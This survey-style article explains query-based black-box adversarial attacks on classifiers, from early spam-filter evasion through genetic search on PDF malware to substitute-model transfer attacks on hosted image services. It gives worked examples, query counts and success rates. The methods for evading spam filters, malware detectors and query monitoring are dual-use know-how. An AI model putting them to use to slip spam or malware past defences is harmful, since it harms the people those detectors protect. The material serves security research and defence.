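# Perturbation-trial black-box attacks on classifiers

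## How the attack works in outline

A perturbation-trial black-box attack uses trial and error to make a classifier give a wrong answer. The attacker changes an input slightly, submits it, and checks the output. If the change brought the classifier closer to an error, the attacker keeps it. The attacker then tries another change, and repeats this until the classifier gives a wrong answer. The attacker does not need a copy of the classifier or any knowledge of how it works inside, only the ability to submit inputs and see the outputs, which every customer of an online image recognition service has.

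### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "lorry" for a photograph. Most classifiers that researchers attack are neural networks, which pass the input through many layers of arithmetic. The constants in that arithmetic, called parameters, come from training on examples whose classes are known. The network outputs a confidence score for each class, and the class with the highest score is its prediction, or label.

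An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, although its true class stays the same. The difference between the changed input and the original is called the perturbation. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an adversarial example more loosely as "a modified testing sample that induces misclassification or misbehavior" in a deployed model. Its glossary sets no limit on the size of the modification. The taxonomy classes the attack as evasion, in which the attacker alters the inputs to a finished model, rather than poisoning, in which the attacker interferes with the model's training.

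Researchers who attack image classifiers need a stricter definition, because without a limit on the perturbation the attacker could submit a photograph of a different thing. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) gives a typical formal version. It starts with a clean input x₀ that the classifier gets right and a perturbation budget ε, the largest perturbation allowed. An input x is an adversarial example if it lies within distance ε of x₀ and the classifier's prediction for x differs from its prediction for x₀.

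Distance here means a norm of the perturbation δ = x − x₀, and two norms are in common use:

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel, max |δᵢ|.
- The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …), with one term for every pixel value.

An ℓ∞ budget suits a faint change spread over the whole picture, while an ℓ2 budget allows a strong change in a few places. For example, a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Shifting every number by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, gives a perturbation with an ℓ∞ norm of 0.01 and an ℓ2 norm of about 3.9. Shifting a single number from 0 to 1 gives a perturbation with a norm of 1 by either measure.

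Both norms stand in for a human judgement that the picture still shows the same thing. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) point out in *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks, that attack papers assume the perturbation leaves the true class unchanged. This assumption is reasonable for a small ε, but real attackers need not keep within any ε. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing web pages, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images. Such changes can be large under a norm even when they don't trouble a human reader.

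An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class. A targeted attack is harder because the output must be a specific class that the attacker chose beforehand. For example, if the classifier labels a picture of a cat as a fox, an untargeted attack has succeeded, but a targeted attack meant to produce "lorry" has not.

### What the attacker can see and spend

Black-box access means the attacker can submit inputs and read outputs but cannot see the model's parameters or gradients. A gradient lists how fast a score changes as each pixel changes. An attacker with full knowledge of the model, called white-box access, can compute the gradient and use it to choose how to change the image, but a black-box attacker has to find useful changes some other way. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical kind because they work through interfaces that exist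 for normal use.

*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a software library and benchmark, also applies the term "black-box" to attacks that never query the target. In these, the attacker fools a substitute model on their own machine and hopes the same input will fool the target. The attacks covered here do query the target, and how much the attacker learns from each query depends on what the system returns.

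Suya and colleagues distinguish three kinds of feedback. The most detailed is a full list of scores for every class, which is practical for a provider when there are few classes. Many commercial services return top-k scores, which cover only the k most likely classes. Google's Cloud Vision service draws on tens of thousands of labels, so a full list would be of little use to a customer, and Clarifai's image-recognition models return scores for at most 200 classes. The least detailed feedback is the label alone, as when a face-recognition tool returns "match" or "no match". Score-based attacks use the confidence scores, while label-only attacks, also called decision-based or hard-label attacks, use only the predicted class.

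Top-k feedback is common in practice, but Suya and colleagues found only one attack designed specifically for it, by Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), who called it the partial-information setting. *Partial Information Attacks on Real-world AI*, a labsix post by the same researchers, notes that Google's service returns a varying number of classes with scores that are hard to interpret. A targeted attacker also can't see the target class's score when that class is not on the list, and so can't tell whether a change raised it. The researchers therefore started with a picture of the target class and gradually turned it into the picture they wanted misclassified, while keeping the target class in the output.

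Suya and colleagues later built a stronger top-k attack and tested it in the targeted setting, with a limit of 100,000 queries and only the highest score visible. It clearly beat the 2018 attack but did worse than an attack that used only labels. An attacker can ignore the score, so seeing it cannot make the task harder, and the weaker result must come from the attack methods.

Besides the perturbation budget, the attacker has a query budget, which is the maximum number of queries they can make while attacking one input. Providers limit the rate of queries and charge for them, and a long run of queries may raise suspicion. An attacker who has the model on their own hardware can query it without limit, even if it is encrypted in a secure enclave (a part of the processor that hides its contents even from the machine's owner). A malware author, however, may have no way to query the victim's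 scanner even once.

*FP-ZOO*, a 2025 paper on a newer attack, reports that some early methods needed up to hundreds of thousands of queries, while Vassilev and colleagues report that recent ones typically need fewer than 1,000. These figures depend heavily on the norm, on ε and on whether the attack is targeted. So does the attack success rate, which is the share of attacked inputs for which the attacker finds an adversarial example within the query and perturbation budgets. A success rate is hard to interpret unless both budgets are reported with it.

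### The four-step loop

Zheng and colleagues fitted 29 query attacks into the same four steps, though what happens in each step differs between score-based and label-only attacks.

1. **Initialise.** Choose a starting input.
2. **Query.** Submit the current input and record the scores or the label.
3. **Generate a perturbation.** Use the feedback so far, or chance, to propose a change.
4. **Accept or reject.** If the change passes a test, add it to the current input; otherwise discard it.

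Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the attack succeeds or the query budget runs out. Most of the field's new ideas concern step 3, where some methods estimate a gradient from several queries and others choose changes at random.

Step 4 needs a measure of progress. The label is too coarse for a score-based attacker, because it stays the same until the moment of success. The usual measure is the margin: the score of the original class minus the highest score of any other class. With s(x, y) for the score that the classifier gives to class y on input x, the margin is

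M(x) = s(x, y) − max s(x, t), with the maximum taken over all classes t other than y.

An untargeted attack succeeds when the margin falls below zero, because another class then scores higher than the original. Suppose a classifier scores a photograph 0.60 for cat, 0.25 for fox and 0.15 for dog. The margin is 0.35. If a small change brings the scores to 0.52, 0.33 and 0.15, the label is still "cat", but the margin has dropped to 0.19, so the attacker knows the change helped. For a targeted attack, the margin is the highest score of any class other than the target, minus the target's own score, and the attack again succeeds when the margin is negative.

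The test in step 4 is then a plain comparison. If xₖ is the current input and x′ the candidate, the rule that Fu and colleagues set out is

xₖ₊₁ = x′ if M(x′) < M(xₖ), and xₖ₊₁ = xₖ otherwise.

The attacker keeps the new input if the margin falls and otherwise goes back to the old one. Every candidate must stay within ε of the original x₀, which limits the total change even as small changes add up. Generating one candidate may take several queries, as it does when the attacker estimates a gradient, so an attack can have far fewer rounds than queries.

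The rule needs only scores that the attacker can compare, so it works even on models that have no gradient. However, an attacker who never accepts a rise in the margin can get stuck at an input where every available change raises it, even though a longer move would have succeeded. Random noise in the scores can also reverse a close comparison. Fu and colleagues criticise existing attacks for concentrating on the next candidate and neglecting both problems. Some defences try to exploit these problems.

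### A four-pixel example

Suppose an image has four pixels, a, b, c and d, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and a classifier's margin on such images is 2a − b + c − 1.5d. The attacker does not know this formula and can only submit images and calculate the margin from the returned scores. All four pixels start at 0.5, and each may change by at most 0.1 (an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1). The attacker takes the pixels in order and tries a full step in one direction, then in the other.

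| Query | Change tried | Image submitted (a, b, c, d) | Margin | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 | starting point |
| 2 | raise a | 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.45 | reject |
| 3 | lower a | 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.05 | keep |
| 4 | lower b | 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.15 | reject |
| 5 | raise b | 0.4, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 | −0.05 | success |

The attack takes five queries and ends with two accumulated changes, both of which are necessary. Lowering a alone leaves the margin at 0.05, and raising b alone would have left it at 0.15. No single-pixel change could have worked within this budget, because even a, the most influential pixel, can lower the margin by only 0.2 from its starting value of 0.25. The finished perturbation has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1 and an ℓ2 norm of about 0.14.

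An attacker with white-box access would have read the signs from the formula, lowered a and c, raised b and d, and reached a margin of −0.30 without trial and error. The black-box attacker had to use queries to find the signs for a and b, and learned nothing about c and d. The rejected queries were still somewhat useful. Query 2 raised the margin by 0.2, and because this margin is a linear function of the pixels, the opposite step would lower it by 0.2. A neural network's margin is nonlinear, so there the inference is only approximate and holds only for small steps.

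The example makes the method look more efficient than it is because its input is small. Trying each of the 150,528 numbers in an ordinary photograph in both directions could take 301,056 queries, so practical attacks have to change many pixels at once.

### Trial queries

Queries 2 to 5 in the table are trial queries, which are perturbed inputs that the attacker sends to learn how the classifier responds. Trial queries are also called "prying samples". *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) uses the word "probe", and says an attacker can use the answers to train a substitute model or to run an optimisation directly against the target, as in the example above.

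Most trial queries fail, and the classifier labels them correctly. Viewed alone, each looks like an ordinary picture with a little noise. They are easier to notice together, because every candidate in a score-based attack lies within ε of the same original, so no two can be more than 2ε apart. *Blacklight* (2020), a system for detecting query attacks, relies on the fact that the attacker has to send many closely similar inputs, which ordinary users rarely do.

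### Starting from a misclassified input

A score-based attack starts at the natural input, which the classifier gets right, and moves away from it until the label changes. This is a poor starting point for a label-only attacker, because the label is informative only near the decision boundary, the surface in input space where the predicted class changes. In the four-pixel example, the first four queries would all have returned the same label, so the attacker could not have told that lowering the value of a was better than raising it.

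Label-only attacks therefore usually start on the far side of that boundary, at an input the classifier already gets wrong, and move back towards the natural one. For a targeted attack, the starting point can be any picture of the target class. The test in step 4 changes so that the attacker keeps a candidate if it is closer to the natural input and still misclassified. Zheng and colleagues formulate this as minimising the distance to the original on the condition that the misclassification persists. Because the first query already yields a misclassification, the attacker uses the later ones to make the perturbation small enough for the attack to count as a success.

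Suppose the attacker starts with the same four pixels, now with a and b at 0.1 and c and d at 0.5, and the classifier puts this image in another class. Moving a and b back to 0.3 restores the original label, so the attacker rejects the step. Moving them only to 0.2 leaves the label wrong, so the attacker keeps that step. Returning b to 0.5 and then raising a to 0.3 also leave the label wrong, but raising a to 0.4 restores it. After six queries the largest change to any pixel is 0.2, still twice the budget. On the seventh, the attacker tries a at 0.4 and b at 0.6, and the label stays wrong. This is the same adversarial example that the score-based attack found in five queries. The last step took some luck, because the attacker could not tell from the earlier labels that raising b to 0.6 would help.

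## Early query attacks on spam, malware and image classifiers, 2005 to 2016

Research on query attacks began with spam filters, in studies where the attacker saw only the filter's labels. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, considered a spammer who opens an account behind the target filter, sends test messages to that account and checks which ones arrive. Earlier work had assumed that the spammer knew the filter perfectly. Lowd and Meek asked how well a spammer could do without that knowledge, and how many test messages the spammer would need.

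### The cheapest message that gets through

The spammer has an ideal message, the one that would sell the most, but the filter blocks it. Changing the message makes it less effective, and some changes do more harm than others. Lowd and Meek therefore gave each message x a cost,

a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᴬ|,

where xᴬ is the ideal message, xᵢ is the value of feature i (for example, whether a certain word is present) and aᵢ is the price of changing that feature. If every price is 1, the cost is the ℓ1 norm of the perturbation, which is the sum of the absolute changes. There is no perturbation budget. The spammer wants the cheapest message that the filter lets through, or at least one whose cost is within a fixed factor of the cheapest. Lowd and Meek counted an attack as efficient if the number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features and the length of the numbers involved.

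### Measuring a linear filter

A linear filter multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. The attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and works in three stages when the features are continuous:

1. **Find two neighbours on either side of the boundary.** Turn the blocked message into the passing one, one feature at a time. At some point the label changes, so the last feature changed must have a weight other than zero. With n features, this takes at most n queries.
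2. **Locate the boundary.** Use binary search on that feature to find the value at which the label changes.
3. **Measure the other features.** Move one unit back from the boundary along the first feature, then find how far each other feature must move to change the label. A feature that needs half a unit has twice the weight of the first one, and a feature that needs four units has a quarter of it.

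Binary search locates the boundary with few queries. Each query tests the midpoint of the interval that contains the boundary, and the answer rules out half of that interval. Narrowing a gap G to a tolerance η takes log₂(G/η) queries, rounded up. For a gap of 10 and a tolerance of 0.01, log₂(1,000) is about 9.97, so ten queries are enough. Another ten would make the result about a thousand times more precise. Later label-only attacks on neural networks use the same step.

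Once the attacker knows the weights, the lowest-cost evasion changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost. Lowd and Meek proved that, for any ε above zero, the whole procedure needs only polynomially many queries to find a message whose cost is within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum.

Boolean features are harder because a word is either present or absent, so there are no intermediate values to search. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the label is NP-complete, meaning that no efficient general method is known. But the attacker can find a passing message with few changes from the ideal one without deciding this. The attack starts from a passing message and tries undoing each of its differences from the ideal one, keeping each step that still gets past the filter. It also tries replacing two differences with a single new one. When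 neither kind of step works, the message has at most twice as many changes as necessary, provided all changes count equally. If a passing message with fewer than half as many changes existed, its most useful change would outweigh the two least useful ones in the current message, and the replacement would have worked.

Lowd and Meek tested the Boolean method on two linear filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The attacker chose from lists of 1,000 or 23,000 English words. The median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the word list, and the longest run took nearly 6.5 million. In every setting, the median attack changed at most 17% more words than the optimum, and the worst changed 50% more. These figures exclude runs in which the attacker never found a starting pair, which were 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other.

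### Word lists that work on many messages

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, a companion paper from the same year, Lowd and Meek looked for words that would help any spam message through, so that an attacker would not need thousands of queries for each message. The attacker takes a message that the filter barely blocks and adds one dictionary word at a time. If the message then passes, the word goes on the list. A version that uses more queries also ranks the good words by testing them against words that the filter associates with spam.

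The table shows how many words had to be added to get half of the blocked spam past each filter. The comparison without queries uses words that are common in ordinary English text but rare in spam.

| Attack | Naive Bayes: words | Naive Bayes: queries | Maximum entropy: words | Maximum entropy: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No queries | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| First good words found | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
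| Best good words | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the naive Bayes filter in ordinary use, but it was much easier to defeat with queries because it gave some words very large weights. An attacker who found those words needed only a few of them. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 queries reasonable for a spammer with 10 million messages to deliver, but thought even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

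They doubted that random errors in the filter's answers would help, since an attacker can repeat a query and average the errors out. Frequent retraining was the only defence they found effective. The attacks cut the amount of spam blocked by 63% to more than 99%, and retraining on the altered messages brought it back to within 1.5% of its original level. But the test used the same word lists before and after retraining. A spammer could query the new filter for a new list, so the defence works only if retraining is faster than the search.

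### Evading a filter without learning its boundary

Lowd and Meek's method for continuous features measures every weight that matters, which gives the attacker an approximate copy of the filter. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, showed that an attacker does not need this copy to evade a classifier. A convex-inducing classifier divides the input space into two regions, at least one of which is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. Linear filters are convex-inducing, and so are anomaly detectors that accept everything inside a sphere. The number of queries needed to learn the whole boundary of a general convex region can grow exponentially with the number of features.

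Finding one low-cost evasion can take far fewer queries. Suppose the blocked region is convex and cost is measured by the ℓ1 function above. The attacker picks a cost C and, for each of the n features, submits two messages, one that raises only that feature and one that lowers it, each by enough to cost exactly C. If the filter blocks all 2n messages, it must also block every other message that costs C or less, because those messages lie between the ones already tested. The attacker then tries a higher C. If one of the messages passes, the attacker has an evasion at cost C and tries a lower C.

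This is again a binary search, but each step now takes up to 2n queries. With 1,000 features and ten steps, the attack needs at most 20,000 queries. Nelson and colleagues also gave a faster version, and proved that in the worst case any method needs at least as many queries as there are features. The attacker still learns very little about most of the boundary.

The result depends on which region is convex and on how the attacker measures the change to the input. If the passing region is convex, the number of queries grows roughly with the fifth power of the number of features. For 1,000 features that is about 10¹⁵ queries, which is polynomial growth but far too many to send. If the blocked region is convex and the change is measured by the ℓ2 norm, the number can grow exponentially. The lower bound implies that, with 1,000 features, finding an evasion within a factor of two of the smallest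 possible change can take more than 10⁶² queries. This is the worst case over all convex regions for an attacker who insists on a nearly minimal change. An attacker who will accept any misclassified input within a perturbation budget may need far fewer queries.

Nelson and colleagues also noted that their attacker can submit any combination of feature values, whereas a real spammer has to write an email that produces those values and may not know what the features are. They added that the queries surround the ideal message, which makes the attacker's aim easy to infer.

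### Genetic search on PDF malware

Producing a real object is a more serious problem for malware, because a random edit can easily break a file or disable its malicious code. Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, dealt with this by testing every altered file twice. The target classifier returned a maliciousness score, and a sandbox (an isolated virtual machine) opened the file to check that it still behaved like the original. They set no norm limit on the changes, so a variant could differ from the original by any amount as long as it kept the same behaviour.

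The search used genetic programming, which improves a group of candidates through random changes and selection. It began with 48 variants of one malicious file and ran for up to 20 generations. In each generation, the program randomly deleted, inserted or replaced parts of the files, using material from harmless PDFs. It then gave each working variant a fitness value. For a classifier with a threshold of 0.5, this was 0.5 minus the score, so a positive value meant the classifier had labeled a malicious file harmless. With two classes whose scores add up to 1, this is the margin divided by −2. Variants that no longer worked received the lowest fitness, and the program replaced them with the original file or with one of the best variants found earlier. It also saved successful sequences of edits and tried them on later files.

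Xu and colleagues attacked two classifiers, a re-implementation of PDFrate and Hidost. PDFrate combines the votes of many decision trees, while Hidost is a support vector machine, which separates the classes with a boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The search found evasive variants of all 500 starting files for both classifiers. On one desktop computer, it took an average of about 16 minutes per file for PDFrate and 5 minutes for Hidost. Most of that time was spent running the sandbox, which could test about 1,000 files an hour, so these averages correspond to roughly 270 and 80 variants per file.

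Xu and colleagues chose the 500 files from an archive of 10,980, keeping only those that both classifiers detected and whose behaviour the sandbox could reproduce. The second condition removed most of the archive. The result is still striking for Hidost, which its designers had built to resist evasion. In their strongest test, the number of malicious files it missed rose only from 28 to 30 out of 5,000. That test used a fixed strategy, whereas the genetic search could adjust to the classifier's output.

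Variants that evaded Hidost also evaded PDFrate for 388 of the 500 files, but variants that evaded PDFrate also evaded Hidost for only two. Xu and colleagues suggested that hiding the scores could make their search much harder, perhaps infeasible. *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017) later reported an attack that evaded both classifiers for every file in its evaluation set without using their scores.

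### Local search on pixels

Image classifiers are easier to query in one respect, since any array of valid pixel values is an image. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016), in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, began with a simple attack that needs only labels. The attacker chooses a pixel at random, changes it strongly and checks whether the label changes. A few attempts were often enough on small images, while large ones required changing a random set of about 50 pixels. However, the new values could fall outside the range a real image can have.

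Their second attack chose the pixels more carefully, using the score of the true class. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, the later published version, set it out as a local search:

1. Select 10% of the pixels at random.
2. Change each selected pixel separately, and record the score of the true class.
3. In the current image, change the five pixels that lowered the score most. The strength of this change can differ from the one used in the test.
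4. Stop if the label is now wrong. Otherwise, select the pixels in a small square around each of those five and return to step 2.

The attack changed five pixels per round for at most 150 rounds, so it could change no more than 750 pixels. It left each changed pixel alone for the next 30 rounds. Unlike the loop described earlier, it kept each round's five changes without checking whether together they had lowered the score.

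Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan reported the classifier's error rate on the whole test set before and after the attack. Both rates include images that the classifier got wrong before the attack. The last column of the table therefore gives an estimated attack success rate on the images that the classifier initially got right, assuming that the others stayed misclassified.

| Images and network | Error before | Error after | Pixels changed, on average | Estimated success rate |
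|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, Network-in-Network | 0.33% | 91.42% | 2.24% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 small photographs, Network-in-Network | 11.65% | 97.63% | 3.75% | 97% |
| STL-10 photographs, Network-in-Network | 29.81% | 58.17% | 1.20% | 40% |
| ImageNet photographs, VGG CNN-S | 58.27% | 93.59% | 0.43% | 85% |
| ImageNet photographs, 19-layer VGG | 46.40% | 72.07% | 0.55% | 48% |

For CIFAR-10, 3.75% of an image is about 38 of its 1,024 pixels, and for the first ImageNet network, 0.43% is about 216 of 50,176. The attack failed on roughly half of the images that the 19-layer network had classified correctly, so it was less reliable than the highest error rates suggest. Targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded on 21% to 72% of images, depending on the target class.

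The attack could need many queries even when it changed few pixels. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan treated the number of changed pixels as a bound on the average number of queries, but step 2 uses a query for every pixel it tests. On an ImageNet photograph, the first round takes about 5,000 queries. Each later round can take up to 605, because the five squares contain 121 pixels each. An attack that changes 216 pixels needs about 43 rounds, so it could use about 30,000 queries. Random-search attacks later reduced the number of queries by changing many pixels in each one. Pixel-by-pixel search has also continued in attacks such as *GreedyPixel* (2025), which uses a substitute model to decide which pixels to try first, then queries the target to decide which changes to keep.

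## Substitute-model attacks and how they differ from direct trials, 2016 to 2018

An attacker can also use queries to build an imitation of the target and then attack the imitation. Lowd and Meek's spammer could copy a linear filter by measuring its weights, but a neural network has too many parameters for that. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Deep Learning Systems using Adversarial Examples* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues instead trained a second network, the substitute model, to give the same labels as the target. The attacker knows the substitute's parameters, so they can compute its gradients and find adversarial examples for it without further queries. The attack succeeds if those examples also fool the target, an effect known as transfer.

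### Training the substitute

The method needs only labels. The attacker can't ask for the label of every possible input, since even a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 brightness levels has 256⁷⁸⁴ versions. Random noise didn't work either. Papernot and colleagues tried it, and the substitutes failed to learn, probably because noise looks nothing like the images the target normally receives. They therefore began with a few realistic inputs and derived the rest from those:

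1. **Collect.** Gather a small set of typical inputs, such as ten images of each digit from 0 to 9.
2. **Choose a design.** Pick a type of network that suits the task.
3. **Label.** Send each input to the target and record the label.
4. **Train.** Train the substitute on the labelled inputs.
5. **Extend.** Make one new input from each existing one by moving it in the direction in which the substitute's output changes most. Add the new inputs to the set and return to step 3.

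If the target gave input x the label y, and F(x, y) is the substitute's score for that class, the new input in step 5 is

x′ = x + λ · sign(∇F(x, y)).

Here ∇F is the gradient with respect to the pixels, and λ is the step size, usually 0.1. With λ = 0.1, a pixel at 0.5 moves to 0.6 if brightening it raises the score, and to 0.4 if brightening it lowers the score. These are the directions in which additional labels most help the substitute match the target.

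After a few rounds the attacker stops querying the target and attacks the substitute. Papernot and colleagues mostly used the fast gradient sign method, which computes one gradient and shifts every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the substitute's error. The attacker then sends the altered image to the target.

Each round doubles the training set, so starting with n inputs and running ρ rounds takes n · 2^ρ queries. With 100 starting inputs, that is 800 queries after three rounds, 6,400 after six and 102,400 after ten. To slow this growth, the attacker can double the set for the first few rounds and then extend only a random selection of it. With three rounds of doubling and 400 new inputs in each later round, six rounds take 2,000 queries and ten take 3,600.

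### Tests on MetaMind, Amazon and Google

Papernot and colleagues tested the attack on three services, run by Amazon, Google and MetaMind, that trained and hosted classifiers for customers. They uploaded training images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and each service built a classifier from them. They didn't know what kind of model Amazon or Google would use, and MetaMind revealed only that it used deep learning.

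MetaMind's classifier was 94.97% accurate. One substitute, started from 150 MNIST test images, produced adversarial examples that MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of the time at ε = 0.3. A second substitute started from 100 digits the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad, and MetaMind misclassified 78.72% of its examples. Papernot and colleagues report 6,400 queries, which matches the formula for 100 starting images. For 150 images and six rounds, the formula gives 9,600.

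Neither substitute classified digits well, with accuracies of 81.20% and 67.00%, but the attack needs only a substitute whose decision boundaries are close to the target's. In a separate test on traffic signs, adversarial examples made with a 60%-accurate substitute transferred at least about as well as those made with two 71%-accurate substitutes.

For Amazon and Google, the researchers compared a neural network substitute with logistic regression, a simpler model that computes each class's score from a weighted sum of the pixels. The table shows the share of 10,000 adversarial examples that each service misclassified, again at ε = 0.3.

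| Queries | Amazon, network substitute | Amazon, logistic substitute | Google, network substitute | Google, logistic substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, with random selection | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

The 2,000-query runs also reversed the sign of λ every few rounds, which made the substitutes match their targets more closely.

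These rates are high partly because the targets were weak. Amazon's model was a logistic regression, according to its documentation, and both services misclassified about 8% of ordinary test digits. The perturbation was also large. An ε of 0.3 lets every pixel change by almost a third of the full brightness range, although Papernot and colleagues judged the digits still readable. The tests showed that an attacker could fool a remotely hosted model of unknown type with fewer than a thousand labels, but not that the same effort would defeat a carefully trained classifier for photographs.

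### When transfer works and when it fails

Transfer depends on the two models making similar mistakes. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, trained five models of each type on separate parts of MNIST and tried each model's adversarial examples on the others. More than 94% transferred between any two logistic regressions, and at least 49% between any two neural networks. Transfer between different types of model was less predictable. A neural network misclassified 0.82% to 38.27% of the examples made for other types, while a decision tree misclassified 47% to 89%.

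*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) studied five networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. When untargeted examples were made for one network, each of the other four misclassified between 61% and 95% of them. The perturbations were fairly strong, typically about 23 brightness levels out of 255. Examples changed by less than two levels fooled the network they were made for but transferred poorly. The networks' gradients pointed in unrelated directions, but their decision boundaries lay in similar places, which Liu and colleagues offered as a partial explanation for transfer.

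A second network almost never assigned targeted examples to their target class. A targeted example has to land in one particular class's region on both networks, so the networks must be much more similar than they need to be for an untargeted example to transfer. Liu and colleagues got better results by attacking several local models at once, since a perturbation that fools all of them is more likely to fool another. They also fooled Clarifai's image-recognition service this way, without querying it to train a substitute.

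An unsuitable local model can make the attack nearly useless. In *Exploring the Space of Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, Bhagoji, He and colleagues (2017) made adversarial examples for a large ResNet, a widely used kind of deep image network, and tried them on two other classifiers of small photographs. Another ResNet misclassified up to 99.0% of the untargeted examples. A simple network with two convolutional layers misclassified at most 37.7%, compared with 22.2% for random noise of the same size. For targeted examples, the highest success rates were 80.3% on the other ResNet and 5.9% on the simple network.

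Papernot and colleagues considered the substitute's design fairly unimportant, but in one of their tests, at ε = 0.4, nine designs gave transfer rates from 43% to 76%, and the design identical to the target's did best. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* attributes poor transfer to overfitting, meaning that the perturbation exploits peculiarities of the substitute that the target doesn't share. Published transfer rates may also overstate how well a real attacker would do. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have No Label Space Overlap* points out that the standard test uses two models trained on the same data with the same classes.

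The target's training also affects how often a substitute's examples fool it. In adversarial training, the defender adds adversarial examples to the training data with their correct labels. Papernot and colleagues trained one MNIST network on examples with ε = 0.3, and only 1.31% of their substitute's examples then fooled it at that ε. When they trained with ε = 0.15 instead, 38.54% of the substitute's examples fooled the network at ε = 0.3, compared with 10.12% of those computed from the target's own gradients. The weaker training had made the target's gradients misleading without moving its decision boundary far enough. The substitute attack avoids this problem because it uses the substitute's gradients instead of the target's.

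### The two attacks point by point

In a direct trial, the attacker uses each query to test a change to the input they want misclassified. In a substitute attack, each query instead adds one label to the training set for the substitute model. The attacker computes the perturbation later on their own machine, so they do not have to include the input they want misclassified among the queries.

A substitute attack requires most of its queries and computing time up front, whereas a direct attack starts again with each new image. Papernot and colleagues used 800 queries to make 10,000 adversarial examples for Amazon's classifier. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) compares a substitute attack on MNIST with a direct attack that estimates gradients from scores. The substitute took about six minutes to train and then 0.002 seconds per image with the fast gradient sign method, while the direct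 attack took about 1.4 minutes per image. But a substitute imitates the target as it was when the substitute was trained, so the attacker may have to query the target and train again if the provider replaces the model.

A substitute attack needs typical inputs to start from, a suitable network design and enough computing power to train the substitute. These requirements are hard to meet for large classifiers. Chen and colleagues considered substitute training impractical against Inception-v3, an ImageNet network with 1,000 classes, because the substitute would have to be comparably large and need a very large number of labelled inputs. A direct attacker can start with only the image to be changed. However, the efficient direct attacks of this period used confidence scores, while the substitute attack by Papernot and colleagues used only labels.

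A direct attacker who sees scores can track the margin as it falls and knows when the attack has succeeded. A substitute attacker knows only that the example fools the substitute. One more query will show whether it also fools the target, but if it doesn't, the label the target returns gives little help in correcting it. This limitation matters less to a spammer with thousands of interchangeable messages than to someone who needs one particular image to be misclassified.

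The difference in success was greatest for targeted attacks. Chen and colleagues gave their substitute the same design as the target, which should have helped the substitute attack. The table compares the better result from two ways of attacking the substitute with the better result from two versions of their direct attack.

| Test | Substitute attack | Direct attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, untargeted | 40.6% | 100% |
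| MNIST, targeted | 26.7% | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 76.1% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 11.5% | 97.0% |

The 40.6% on MNIST is less than half of what Papernot and colleagues achieved against the hosted services, even though Chen and colleagues allowed a larger ε of 0.4. The most likely reason is that Chen and colleagues attacked a deep network, while Amazon's model was a logistic regression.

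The attacks also leave different traces. A direct attack produces a long run of queries that all resemble one image. Substitute training spreads its queries over many images, though some are closely related. After six rounds of doubling, each starting image has become a group of 64, in which each new image differs from the one it was made from by at most 0.1 per pixel. After training, the provider sees only one query for each attacked input. Papernot and colleagues argued that attackers could also divide the training queries among several accounts to avoid detection. They didn't test this against a detector, and a direct attacker could also use several accounts.

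### The laboratory comparison of 2018

*Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms* (Bhagoji, He and colleagues, 2018) compared direct attacks with transfer attacks on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes. The direct attack raised and lowered pixel values and estimated the gradient from the changes in the scores. The full version measured every pixel value separately, while another used fewer queries by measuring random groups of eight together. The transfer attack used a local model trained on representative data without querying the target, unlike the substitute of Papernot and colleagues, which was trained using queries. The perturbation limits were ε = 0.3 for MNIST and 8 brightness levels out of 255 for CIFAR-10.

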